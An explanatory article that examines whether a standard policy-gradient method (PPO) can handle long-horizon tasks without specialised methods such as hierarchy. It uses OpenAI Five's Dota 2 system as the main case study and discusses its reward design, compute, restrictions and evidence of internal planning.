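# Generic reinforcement learning on tasks thought to need specialised methods

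## The claim, and what "generic" and "specialised" mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned rewards. Getting this to work is often hard, so researchers have built special methods for difficult settings, such as long tasks, tasks with rare rewards, and games in which players can't see their opponents' cards.

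In June 2018 OpenAI announced that five neural networks had begun to beat amateur teams at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. The networks had learned with a scaled-up version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm OpenAI had published a year before. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning researchers, including its own, had generally believed that such long time horizons would require fundamentally new advances, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level controller sets goals and a low-level one carries them out. It now thought that researchers "haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", at least when the algorithms are run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring.

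Alex Irpan, a reinforcement learning researcher, wrote on his blog the same month that he had never seen the huge number of possible actions as a real obstacle, and that an earlier bot for the one-against-one game had already coped with hidden information. The time horizon surprised him most, because he had expected a problem that hard to need something besides PPO. He also joked that everyone in the field eventually decides that hierarchy and exploration are the problems to solve.

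Before the result, Irpan (2017) wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot And I Have Opinions* that current approaches could solve neither StarCraft nor Dota 2 and that the field needed new ideas. OpenAI's own earlier view is less clear. In 2018 it described the result as contrary to its expectations when the project started, around the end of 2016. But by November 2017 the Dota team already sounded confident in scale. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a podcast interview, Szymon Sidor of OpenAI said that scaling up the team's existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve, and that a good engineer was worth more to the project than someone spending months on "exotic models". This does not contradict the 2018 statement, but it suggests that the original expectation had weakened inside the project well before the announcement.

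### Reward, value and advantage

A small example can illustrate the vocabulary, which follows *Part 1*, the opening page of OpenAI's introductory course on reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. A token worth 1 point is one step to the left, and a token worth 3 points is three steps to the right, at the end of the corridor. Picking up either token ends the attempt.

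The robot is the agent. Its observation is what its sensors detect at each step, such as the square it stands on. The full state of the world also includes the tokens, which the robot cannot see from the fork. Its action at the fork is to go left or right. The reward is the number of points it gets at each step, and the return is the sum of rewards over the attempt, usually with later rewards counting less. A reward that arrives $l$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^l$, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return for going left is 1. The return for going right is $0.9^2 \times 3 = 2.43$, because the big token arrives two steps later than the small one would have.

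A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The value of a situation, $V(s)$, is the return the robot can expect from there under its current policy. If the untrained robot goes left or right at the fork with equal probability, the fork's value is the average of 1 and 2.43, or 1.715. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the situation, which here is +0.715 for right and −0.715 for left. Advantages change as the policy improves. Once the robot nearly always turns right, the fork's value is close to 2.43 and the advantage of turning right is close to zero.

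If γ is 0.5 in the same corridor, the big token is worth only 0.75 from the fork, the advantage of going right becomes −0.125, and the robot learns to take the small token. A learner that discounts too steeply won't learn to wait for a larger reward, however much it practises.

### The policy gradient and PPO

A policy gradient method adjusts the weights directly so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights:

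$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \,|\, s_t)$$

The term with the gradient sign ∇ is the change in the weights that would make the action taken at time $t$ more probable. The estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ scales that change, and reverses it if the advantage is negative. Summing the results over a batch of N recorded steps and dividing by N gives their average. The rule is generic in the sense that nothing in the formula is specific to corridors, robot joints or Dota heroes.

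The plain version wastes data, since it makes one update per batch and then needs fresh experience. Taking many steps on the same batch tends to wreck the policy, because the data came from the old policy and says less and less about the new one. PPO allows several passes by removing the incentive to move far. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. PPO then maximises

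$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where the 𝔼 with a hat is again an average over the batch, "clip" forces the ratio into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Take an action with an advantage of +1 that the new policy has already made one and a half times as likely. The unclipped term is 1.5, the clipped term is 1.2, and the objective counts the smaller. Raising the probability further would still leave 1.2, so the push stops. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way, as the other cases show.

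| Ratio ρ | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Counted | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No further push upwards |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Push to restore a good action |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No further push downwards |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Push to undo a bad action |

Clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks. They scored each variant on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result obtained. The objective averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Without clipping or any other penalty it averaged −0.39, which is worse than random, mostly because it failed badly on one task. A generic algorithm can therefore involve engineering, as long as nobody engineered it for the task in question.

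OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of the same introductory course, warns that even with clipping, the new policy can end up too far from the old one, and that implementations use various tricks to prevent this. It also notes that PPO explores only by sampling from its own policy, which grows less random during training and can get stuck in a local optimum. This is one reason to take seriously OpenAI's condition about a reasonable way of exploring.

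PPO counts as standard because it is widely used, not because it performs best everywhere. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular algorithms of its type. In the original tests on 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest on 30, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, had the better final score on 28, compared with 19 for PPO.

### Estimating the advantage

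The formulas above treat the advantage as known, but in practice the learner has to estimate it, and this is the difficult part for long tasks.

One way is to play the attempt to its end, add up the rewards that followed an action, and subtract the value that the learner had predicted. This is unbiased (for the chosen discount) but very noisy. In a Dota game with some 20,000 decisions, the sum after any one of them mixes its effect with the effects of thousands of others. The alternative is to look one step ahead and trust a learned value function for the rest:

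$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at that step. In the fork example, with γ = 0.9, the first square of the right-hand corridor has a true value of 2.7. When a robot with an accurate value function turned right, two steps before reaching the token, it would compute 0 + 0.9 × 2.7 − 1.715 = 0.715, which equals the advantage. But if its value function still output zero everywhere, it would compute zero, and the good decision would get no credit.

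Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blend the two with a second parameter λ:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The sum reduces to the one-step estimate when λ = 0 and to the full discounted return minus the predicted value when λ = 1. Values in between introduce some bias but reduce noise. More data averages out noise, but bias can lead the policy to a poor solution however much data there is.

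The same paper gives technical reasons for pessimism about long horizons. The noise in a policy gradient grows with the length of the task. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ below 1, which in effect ignores consequences much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away. A designer therefore has to accept either very noisy gradients or a short-sighted agent. Hierarchy looks like a way around this, since a controller that makes one decision every few minutes faces a task with few steps.

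The Dota system tackled the difficulty directly. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that they used PPO with this estimator and λ = 0.95. At that setting the weight on later terms falls by about 5% a step, so most of it lies within the first 20 steps or so, which is under three seconds of play. Consequences minutes away must therefore have been credited to an action mainly through the value network's predictions. This is calculated from the published settings and the team did not measure it, but it suggests that enough data may have made those predictions good enough to handle the long horizon.

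### Discount horizon and half-life

How long is a long horizon? Two measures are in circulation, and they give different numbers for the same agent. Berner and colleagues use the discount horizon,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the game time that one step takes, 0.133 seconds in their system. A reward at distance H keeps about 37% of its weight. OpenAI, in the 2018 announcement, used the half-life, the distance at which a reward keeps half its weight. The half-life is $T \ln 2 / (-\ln \gamma)$, which for γ close to 1 comes to about 0.69 of H. During the training run described in the announcement, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997.

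| γ | Discount horizon H | Half-life | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 346 |
| 0.9997 | 443 seconds (7.4 minutes) | 307 seconds (5.1 minutes) | 2,310 |

So "five minutes" and "seven minutes" can describe the same setting, and neither is a cut-off. Even at γ = 0.9997, though, a win 45 minutes away counts for only about 0.2% of its face value at the start of the game, and at 0.998 it counts for effectively nothing. The agent needed nearer rewards, or the value of the positions those rewards led to, to connect the start of the game to the end.

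Dota's five-minute half-life is 600 times the longest in the original PPO paper, which OpenAI gave as 0.5 seconds. OpenAI also cited half-lives of 4.4 and 46 seconds from two other papers. Comparing seconds somewhat overstates the difference, because a learning algorithm works in steps and the length of a step varies between tasks. The default discount in OpenAI's teaching version of PPO is 0.99, a half-life of 69 steps. Dota's half-life of 2,310 steps is about 33 times that, which is still a large increase.

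### The specialised methods

A specialised method is an algorithm or architecture built for one kind of difficulty. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, for example, is designed for tasks with long horizons. A high-level controller chooses goals or skills, and a low-level policy carries them out over many steps. Value decomposition is designed for teams that share a single reward. It builds the team's value from one value per member, so that each member can learn from its own part.

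Researchers have applied methods from game theory to games with hidden information. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly learns the best reply to the average of its opponent's past strategies. Regret minimisation adds up, at each decision, how much better each alternative would have done, and shifts probability towards the alternatives with the largest totals. A league is a population of agents in which some train specifically to beat certain others. DeepMind used one for its StarCraft system, AlphaStar. Tree search, used in chess and Go programs, looks ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing a move.

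Generic reinforcement learning applies a standard learning rule, usually a policy gradient, with no algorithmic part designed for the task.

### Where the design effort goes

A system with a generic learning rule can still have a lot of knowledge about its task built into it. Irpan illustrated this in 2017 with a bot that completed *Pokémon Red* in record time by following a flowchart that a person had drawn. He argued that judging a game-playing system requires knowing how it represents the game and its actions, how often it acts, how its designers defined the reward, which algorithm it uses and how long it trained. His list sorts fairly naturally into three layers.

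The learning rule is the part covered so far: PPO, its estimator, and whatever might replace or supplement them.

The training set-up is everything the designers arrange around the learning rule, including the rewards, the order in which the agent meets easy and hard situations, random variation in the simulator, and the choice of opponents. Irpan called reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for intermediate events that look useful, one of the big ways to add domain knowledge. OpenAI's Dota agents earned reward for kills and wealth as well as for winning. The boundary between the set-up and the learning rule is not sharp. Schulman and colleagues show that their advantage estimator is mathematically equivalent to shaping the reward with the value function and then discounting more steeply. But the agent learns the value function from experience, while people write the shaped rewards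 by hand.

The interface is what the agent sees and what it can do. The Dota networks received positions and health as numbers from the game's programming interface, so they didn't have to interpret a screen, and hand-written scripts handled some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items. An interface can remove a difficulty without this being obvious. Irpan had expected the five agents to need at least some communication. On reflection he found their teamwork less surprising, because each agent's observations described its teammates in enough detail that it could probably work out what they had just done.

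A claim that "plain reinforcement learning was enough" is usually only about the learning rule. Whether the claim is interesting depends on the other layers and on four questions that apply to every case.

1. Who thought that a special method was needed, and when? A forecast written down beforehand, like Irpan's in 2017, counts for more than a recollection. It also matters what exactly the person doubted: Irpan could see reinforcement learning handling the duel between two heroes, and expected the trouble to come from large-scale strategy.

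2. What did the designers use? The answer has to cover all three layers, since effort saved on the algorithm may reappear in the reward or the simulator.

3. Did anyone try the special method with equal effort? If a generic method succeeds, the special one was not necessary, but it might still have been cheaper or better. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with tuned versions of its rivals, which is the kind of test that settles such things. Berner and colleagues could not afford the equivalent. They considered other policy gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies early on, and PPO was the first to show progress; their list names no hierarchical method. They also acknowledge that they fixed many details, some of them large, without full ablations, the experiments that change one part of a system to see what it contributes.

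4. What did the designers leave out of the task? Irpan mentions a bot for the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* that beat professionals, provided that both sides played the same character on one particular stage. The Dota system that defeated the world champions in 2019 supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes. A restriction like that may leave the hard part of a problem untouched or may remove it, and only the details of the task can show which.

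## OpenAI Five: Dota 2 with a standard policy-gradient method

A team wins a game of Dota 2 by destroying the ancient, a building in the opposing team's base. Each of the ten players controls one hero. Weak computer-controlled units called creeps walk along three lanes between the bases, and heroes collect gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes. They spend the gold on items that make them stronger.

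Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in a game of Go. Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what the other side is doing elsewhere. In the two games against the world champions, Berner and colleagues counted between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at an average step, depending on the hero.

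Choosing among tens of thousands of possible actions was easier than that number suggests, because the actions were combinations of parts that the network chose separately. It chose the kind of action (about eight kinds were possible at a time, on average), which of up to 189 units to target, which of 81 nearby positions to use, and how many frames to wait. Hand-written filters also removed kinds of action that could not work at that moment, such as casting a spell that was still recharging.

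### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI started with a smaller version of the game, a duel between two heroes. It announced its bot in *Dota 2* (2017), on the day the bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, on stage. The bot had learned from scratch by self-play, training against copies of itself, without tree search or imitation of human games.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a longer post published five days later, gives a more mixed picture. The bot had beaten Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. OpenAI then invited visitors at a tournament to beat it by any means, and in over 1,000 games they found three kinds of exploit. One was to lure dozens of creeps into chasing the player around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell. An earlier version had lost a game to a professional who bought a certain item unusually early, which had never happened in training.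 The team fixed this by adding his purchases to the training games.

The same post suggested starting on the five-against-five game with behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human play. OpenAI had already collected 5.8 million expert games. But OpenAI Five started from random weights and learned without those games, so OpenAI used neither behavioural cloning nor hierarchy, though it had considered both.

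### One training cycle

OpenAI ran PPO on a training system called Rapid, which divided the work among several pools of machines. Experience moved through these pools in a loop.

1. Rollout machines, which were ordinary processors, ran the games. In 80% of games the latest policy played against itself, and in the other 20% it played against an older version.
2. At each step the rollout machine sent the heroes' observations to a separate pool of graphics processors (GPUs). These "forward-pass" machines ran the network and sent back an action sampled from the policy.
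3. After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, the rollout machine passed its record of observations, actions and rewards to an optimiser, and the game carried on.
4. Each optimiser, also a GPU, drew 120 random samples of 16 consecutive steps from its store of recent experience and computed a PPO gradient. The system averaged the gradients from all the optimisers and changed the weights once.
5. After 32 such changes the optimisers published a new version of the network, and the forward-pass machines switched to it, often in the middle of a game.

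The whole loop took a minute or two. At its largest, the system had 1,536 optimisers, so each weight update used nearly three million time steps, each containing the experience of five heroes.

The agent played past versions of itself to prevent what the team called strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its latest version but forgets how to beat other opponents. Each past version had a quality score, and those with higher scores appeared more often. A version's score fell when the current agent beat it and stayed the same when the agent lost, so the agent kept facing opponents it still struggled to beat.

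### Five copies of one network

The final policy was a single network with about 159 million weights, roughly 84% of them in a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer with 4,096 units. An LSTM carries a hidden state from each step to the next, which lets an agent keep track of things it can no longer see.

Five copies of this network, with identical weights, controlled the five heroes. Teammates in Dota share their vision, so the copies received nearly the same observations, plus an input that identified the hero each one was controlling. Each copy kept its own hidden state and had no means of sending messages to the others. (The final version did pool part of the processed observations across the five copies, so that each could use the few inputs that differed between heroes.)

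Coordination therefore had to come from the shared view and from the reward. The team set the reward with a weight τ that it called team spirit. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ by its own actions and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average over the five heroes, hero $i$ receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0, the hero keeps the whole point. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. Full sharing matches the game's aim, but it adds noise to the gradient by rewarding four heroes for something they may have had no part in. In tests on early training, τ = 0 worked best at the very start and about 0.5 worked best a little later. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 while training OpenAI Five.

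### Results against people

The system improved a good deal between its first appearance and its last, and the rules it played under also changed. Berner and colleagues list these matches:

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Both sides with the same heroes |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators, most of them former professionals | 2–1 | Audience chose the system's heroes in the lost game |
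| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Both sides chose heroes |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese professionals | 0–2 | Heroes set in advance |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Mixed |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Mixed |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Two normal drafts, one reversed |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, world champions | 2–0 | Both sides chose heroes |

The two losses in late August came at The International, the game's world championship. Less than a week before the first loss, OpenAI had removed a restriction that had helped its system. Until then, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that fetches items from the shop, and a steady supply of healing items had let the heroes attack almost without pause. In the normal game, a team has one courier, which the enemy can kill. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that it did not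 blame the change for the defeats and that the system needed more training and fewer bugs.

OG had won The International in 2018, but Irpan (2019) pointed out in *OpenAI Finals* that a ranking site placed it only 11th by the time of the match. He didn't think this mattered much, since the system had beaten other professional teams too. He also quoted N0tail, one of OG's players, who believed that his team would win very reliably if it could play 50 games. A short match is weak evidence about whether people can learn to beat a system, as was already clear from the duelling bot.

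OpenAI tested this in April 2019 by opening the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, because human teams often gave up when they were behind or even straight after choosing heroes. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 losses, and one of them accounted for ten, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Ten wins by one team suggest that N0tail may have been right about the best players, though the count leaves out how often that team lost. These results show no exploits as easy as those used against the duelling bot.

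### Compute and the second training run

By the match against OG, OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. For earlier systems, OpenAI (2018) estimates 8 petaflop/s-days for the duelling bot, 11 for the team that beat amateurs in June 2018 and 35 for the version of 5 August. All these figures cover only the optimisers, which made up about 30% of the cost of the final run. Running the games and running the network to choose actions each cost about as much as the optimisers. The agent had played for about 45,000 years of game time.

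OpenAI couldn't practically restart training every time Valve updated the game or the team added a feature, so it developed a technique it called surgery. This transfers the weights of a trained network into one of a different shape. If the new network has an extra input, for example, the weights attached to that input start at zero, so the network behaves exactly as before and can gradually learn to use the new information. The team did this more than twenty times in ten months.

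After the win over OG, OpenAI attributed the improvement since its defeats at The International to eight times as much training compute, and wrote that scale was the fundamental improvement the problem had needed. Between the two events, the team also doubled the size of the LSTM, added observations and items, and let the policy decide when to pay to revive a dead hero. No experiment separated the effects of these changes from those of the extra training, which weakens the evidence for OpenAI's explanation.

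In May 2019 the team began training a new agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final network and the final version of the game throughout. After two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Once the team had settled the design, then, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days was enough to train a stronger agent, which means that part of the original total went into working out the set-up. Rerun still used over 13 times as much compute as the June 2018 system, which fits the view that scale was necessary.

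Rerun still needed some human intervention. One item, the Divine Rapier, drops to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. When the new agents began to use it, their skill kept falling, and they improved again only in a run where the team banned the item. The original system never had this problem. The team guesses that the original agents encountered the Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1, whereas in Rerun the sudden transfers of a valuable item between heroes made the rewards too erratic for the value function to learn.

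### Horizon, batch size and old data

Most of the controlled experiments were much smaller than the main run, covering roughly the first week of training at an eighth of Rerun's scale. The team measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from wins and losses. In the five-against-five game, random play rates 0, a hand-written bot that can beat beginners but not amateurs rates about 105, and the version that beat OG rates 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of the time.

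The experiment most relevant to hierarchy is an exception, because it used a skilled agent. The team continued training an agent that had been trained with a discount horizon of 180 seconds, using horizons from 45 to 720 seconds. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the starting agent, with diminishing returns towards the top of the range. Berner and colleagues conclude that PPO could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes. The experiment shows more directly that counting those distant rewards helped more than the extra noise hurt. It doesn't separate the effect of rewards ten minutes away from that of rewards two or three minutes away, which a longer horizon also weights more heavily.

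The longest horizons also had limited importance. OpenAI Five finished training with a horizon of 840 seconds (14 minutes), but Rerun surpassed it with a horizon of at most 360 seconds.

Larger batches sped up learning, but not in proportion to the extra machines they needed. With eight times the batch size and roughly eight times the machines, training reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast, so it used about three times as much computation in total. The benefit seemed to grow as the agents improved, so these figures may understate how much large batches helped the main run.

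The quality of the data mattered even more. In an early design, the rollout machines finished a whole game before sending anything, so some of the data was hours old when it reached the optimisers, and the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful. In the later tests, data only about eight versions behind, a lag of minutes in a run of many months, slowed learning significantly. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. In the run that reused its data most, about six times on average, the agent appeared to get stuck below 75, worse than the hand-written bot.

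One of PPO's attractions is that it can take several passes over the same data, but at this scale the extra passes hurt, and the team aimed to use each sample about once. Clipping may still have helped the optimisers handle slightly old data, but Berner and colleagues report no run without it. The standard algorithm worked here in large part because of engineering that kept its data fresh, and little of that engineering was specific to Dota.

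### The reward

The learning rule was generic, but the reward was not. The team wrote it at the start of the project from its members' knowledge of the game and changed it little afterwards. These are some of the weights:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
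| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | The hero |
| Recovering from almost no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |

The −0.6 penalty for killing an enemy only reduces the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience. The system then subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. Finally, it multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of game time. Heroes grow so strong late in the game that without this correction the agent would have concentrated on the end and neglected the beginning.

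With these weights, a hero that collects 1,000 gold in the opening minutes receives more reward for it than for winning the game. Discounting widens the gap, because even with the final horizon of 14 minutes, a win 45 minutes away counts for about 4% of its undiscounted reward. The agent could learn much about good play from events that followed its actions within seconds or minutes.

This weakens one of OpenAI's arguments from 2018. OpenAI took the agents' willingness to give up gold to group together and attack towers as a sign that they were optimising over a long horizon. But destroying a tower earned its own reward, most of it given gradually as the tower lost health. Attacking towers does require giving up some immediate income, but the agent could learn that it was worthwhile without planning as far ahead as the end of the game.

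In one of two experiments without intermediate rewards, OpenAI trained a duelling bot that was rewarded only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly, stalled for a while midway through training, and reached a rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for the best duelling bot. (Ratings for the duel are on a different scale from those for the team game.) Some of that gap may come from the smaller amount of hardware rather than the missing rewards, because the experiment ran on 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, while OpenAI lists 60,000 cores and 256 GPUs for the main duelling bot.

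The other experiment used the five-against-five game, with a horizon of about an hour. The agent again learned much more slowly than with the full reward, but it reached 155, which is enough to beat the hand-written bot consistently. It was weak early in the game and better at coordinated fights near the end, as one might expect when the only reward comes at the end. The result surprised the team, and it is probably the best evidence from the Dota experiments that plain PPO can handle a very long task without intermediate rewards. However, 155 is far below 254, and nobody has published a win-only run at full scale.

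### Randomisation and exploration

In March 2017 OpenAI's first agent could beat other bots but became confused when it played people. The team then varied the units' health, speed, starting level and other properties during training, and the agent began to beat humans. Later, when one test player kept winning, the team added more variation and the player began to lose. The system was also changing in other ways, so these before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. It is still plausible that the variation helped, because an agent that only plays itself may see a narrow range of situations.

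Some of the variation in OpenAI Five's training was meant to make exploration easier. Roshan, a powerful monster, is too strong for heroes that play badly, so early agents would have learned to avoid it without discovering that killing it earns rewards. The team set Roshan's health at random, sometimes close to zero, so that even weak agents occasionally succeeded. It also assigned heroes at random to particular lanes and penalised them for leaving, after noticing that all five tended to stay together in one lane. A later test showed that the lane assignments had made little difference. Domain knowledge built into a training set-up doesn't always help, and it's difficult to tell which parts do without such tests.

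To explore within a game, the agents relied on the randomness of their policy and on a standard bonus for keeping it random. The chosen bonus gave the best results in early training, but agents still learned something without it.

### Scripts, inputs and missing heroes

The restrictions changed so much that "OpenAI Five" can refer to quite different systems:

| | June 2018 | The International, August 2018 | April 2019 |
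|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM units | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Average reaction time | 80 ms | 200 ms | 217 ms |
| Heroes | 5, the same for both teams | Pool of 18 | Pool of 17 |
| Couriers | Several | One, which can die | One, which can die |
| Roshan, invisibility and wards (items that reveal part of the map) | Left out | Included | Included |

An obvious objection to the first version was that its reaction time of 80 milliseconds gave it a large advantage. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, at least in laboratory tests. OpenAI raised the agents' reaction time to 200 milliseconds in July 2018, saw no change in how they played, and argued that their strength lay in teamwork. Their later victories over professionals, at about 217 milliseconds, support this argument.

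The agents received about 16,000 values from the game at each step instead of screen images. A human player has to move the view and click on things to find the same information. OpenAI chose this input because it wanted to study strategy and because rendering every frame would have multiplied the project's cost.

Scripts handled several decisions in all versions. They bought items and improved each hero's abilities in a fixed order, chose which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier. During training, the system varied the purchases at random using statistics from human games, the only human game data in the system. The team believed the agent would eventually have played better without the scripts, but by the time it was beating professionals there was little reason to remove them. Handing a decision over to the policy was also risky. When the policy first took over buying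 dead heroes back into the game, it did so worse than the script had, and the agents began to adapt their whole strategy to teammates who misused the option, so the team had to introduce the change gradually.

A search program, rather than reinforcement learning, handled the draft, the stage of the game in which heroes are chosen. The network had an extra output that predicted the probability of winning. OpenAI computed this prediction for every possible pair of line-ups, and the program then picked the hero for which the opponent's best reply would do the least damage. There are 4.9 million pairs with 17 heroes, but there would be about 22 quadrillion with all 117, and as Irpan noted, this method would no longer work.

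The small number of heroes is the most serious restriction, and the evidence on whether the method could have handled more is mixed. In a test of early training, using a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But that test measured skill with just five heroes, at a stage when much of what there is to learn applies to any hero. When OpenAI tried to expand its already skilled system to 25 heroes in 2018 and 2019, the expanded system reached about the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks of training. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI suggested several possible reasons, such as too small a network or too little training for the new heroes, but retired the system without testing any of them.

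### Signs of planning inside the network

An agent that can play a long strategic game without a high-level controller may have learned to set itself goals internally. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, who had all worked on the Dota system, looked for evidence of this.

OpenAI trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict future events, such as which enemy building a hero would help to destroy, from the LSTM's hidden state alone. The training target was 1 just before the event and shrank with each earlier step, so the output reflected both whether the event would happen and how soon. If the decoders can predict an attack well before it starts, the hidden state must contain information about it.

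Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games and found that they could often predict such events 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Hidden states from later in training allowed earlier predictions. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, they predicted that the team would attack a tower at the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

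Raiman and colleagues regard this as evidence of planning. The results are what one would expect if the agent had plans, and it is sensible to change a plan when an enemy appears. But the hidden state also contains a summary of the current situation, which is often enough to predict the next minute. If five heroes are walking towards a weakly defended tower, an attack is likely whether or not anyone planned it a minute ago. The decoders also predicted the enemy's successes, which can't be the agent's own plans. Raiman and colleagues don't report comparing these decoders with ones that saw only the current observations, or changing the hidden state to see whether the heroes then acted differently. Either test would have helped to separate planning from forecasting.

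When PPO adjusted the network, it traced errors back through only 16 steps of the LSTM's memory, or 2.1 seconds. The value function could take account of rewards many minutes away, but nothing in the training directly taught the network to store information that would be useful a minute later. Either the LSTM learned to retain intentions anyway, or it chose what to do afresh at every step and made much the same choice each time. The second possibility would look like planning from outside, and it would mean that the agent had less need of the persistent goals that a hierarchical controller provides.

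### What the result says about hierarchy

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota at a professional level with a standard policy gradient, which refutes the prediction that such a method could not, at least for the version of the game it played. The result does not show whether hierarchy would have helped, because OpenAI did not report training a hierarchical agent on the same task. Advocates of hierarchical methods claim that they explore better and learn from less experience. OpenAI Five does little to counter that claim, because it needed 45,000 years of play, and OpenAI named the need for so much experience as the next problem to work on.

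A search program picked the agents' heroes, and hand-written rules chose which items to build towards. These are some of the decisions with the longest-lasting consequences in Dota. But the agents themselves decided when to attack, when to retreat and how to divide five heroes across the map, and they had to get those decisions right throughout a game to beat professionals. It would therefore go too far to describe the result as a two-level system in which people had written part of the upper level.

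## Long time horizons and whether hierarchy is needed

The claim that long tasks need hierarchy can mean that a flat agent, in which a single policy chooses every basic action, will fail however long it trains. It can also mean that a hierarchical agent gets further with the same experience or computation. Some researchers also suspect that hierarchy emerges inside flat networks during training, in which case nobody has to build it.

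OpenAI Five is strong evidence that Dota doesn't require hierarchical methods, but it doesn't settle whether such methods would learn more efficiently, or whether hierarchy can emerge without being built in. Most of the direct evidence on these questions comes from smaller problems, such as simulated robots, mazes and the dungeon game NetHack.

### Noise and exploration

Long tasks make it harder to tell which actions mattered, and harder to stumble on good behaviour in the first place.

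Suppose the reward at every step carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and one good decision raises the total reward by 1. Over 100 steps, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 10, so the agent needs on the order of 100 attempts to average it down to the size of the effect. Over 10,000 steps, the standard deviation is 100, so the agent needs on the order of 10,000 attempts, each 100 times longer. Making the task 100 times longer therefore multiplies the experience needed by 10,000. Discounting and learned value functions reduce the experience needed but introduce some bias.

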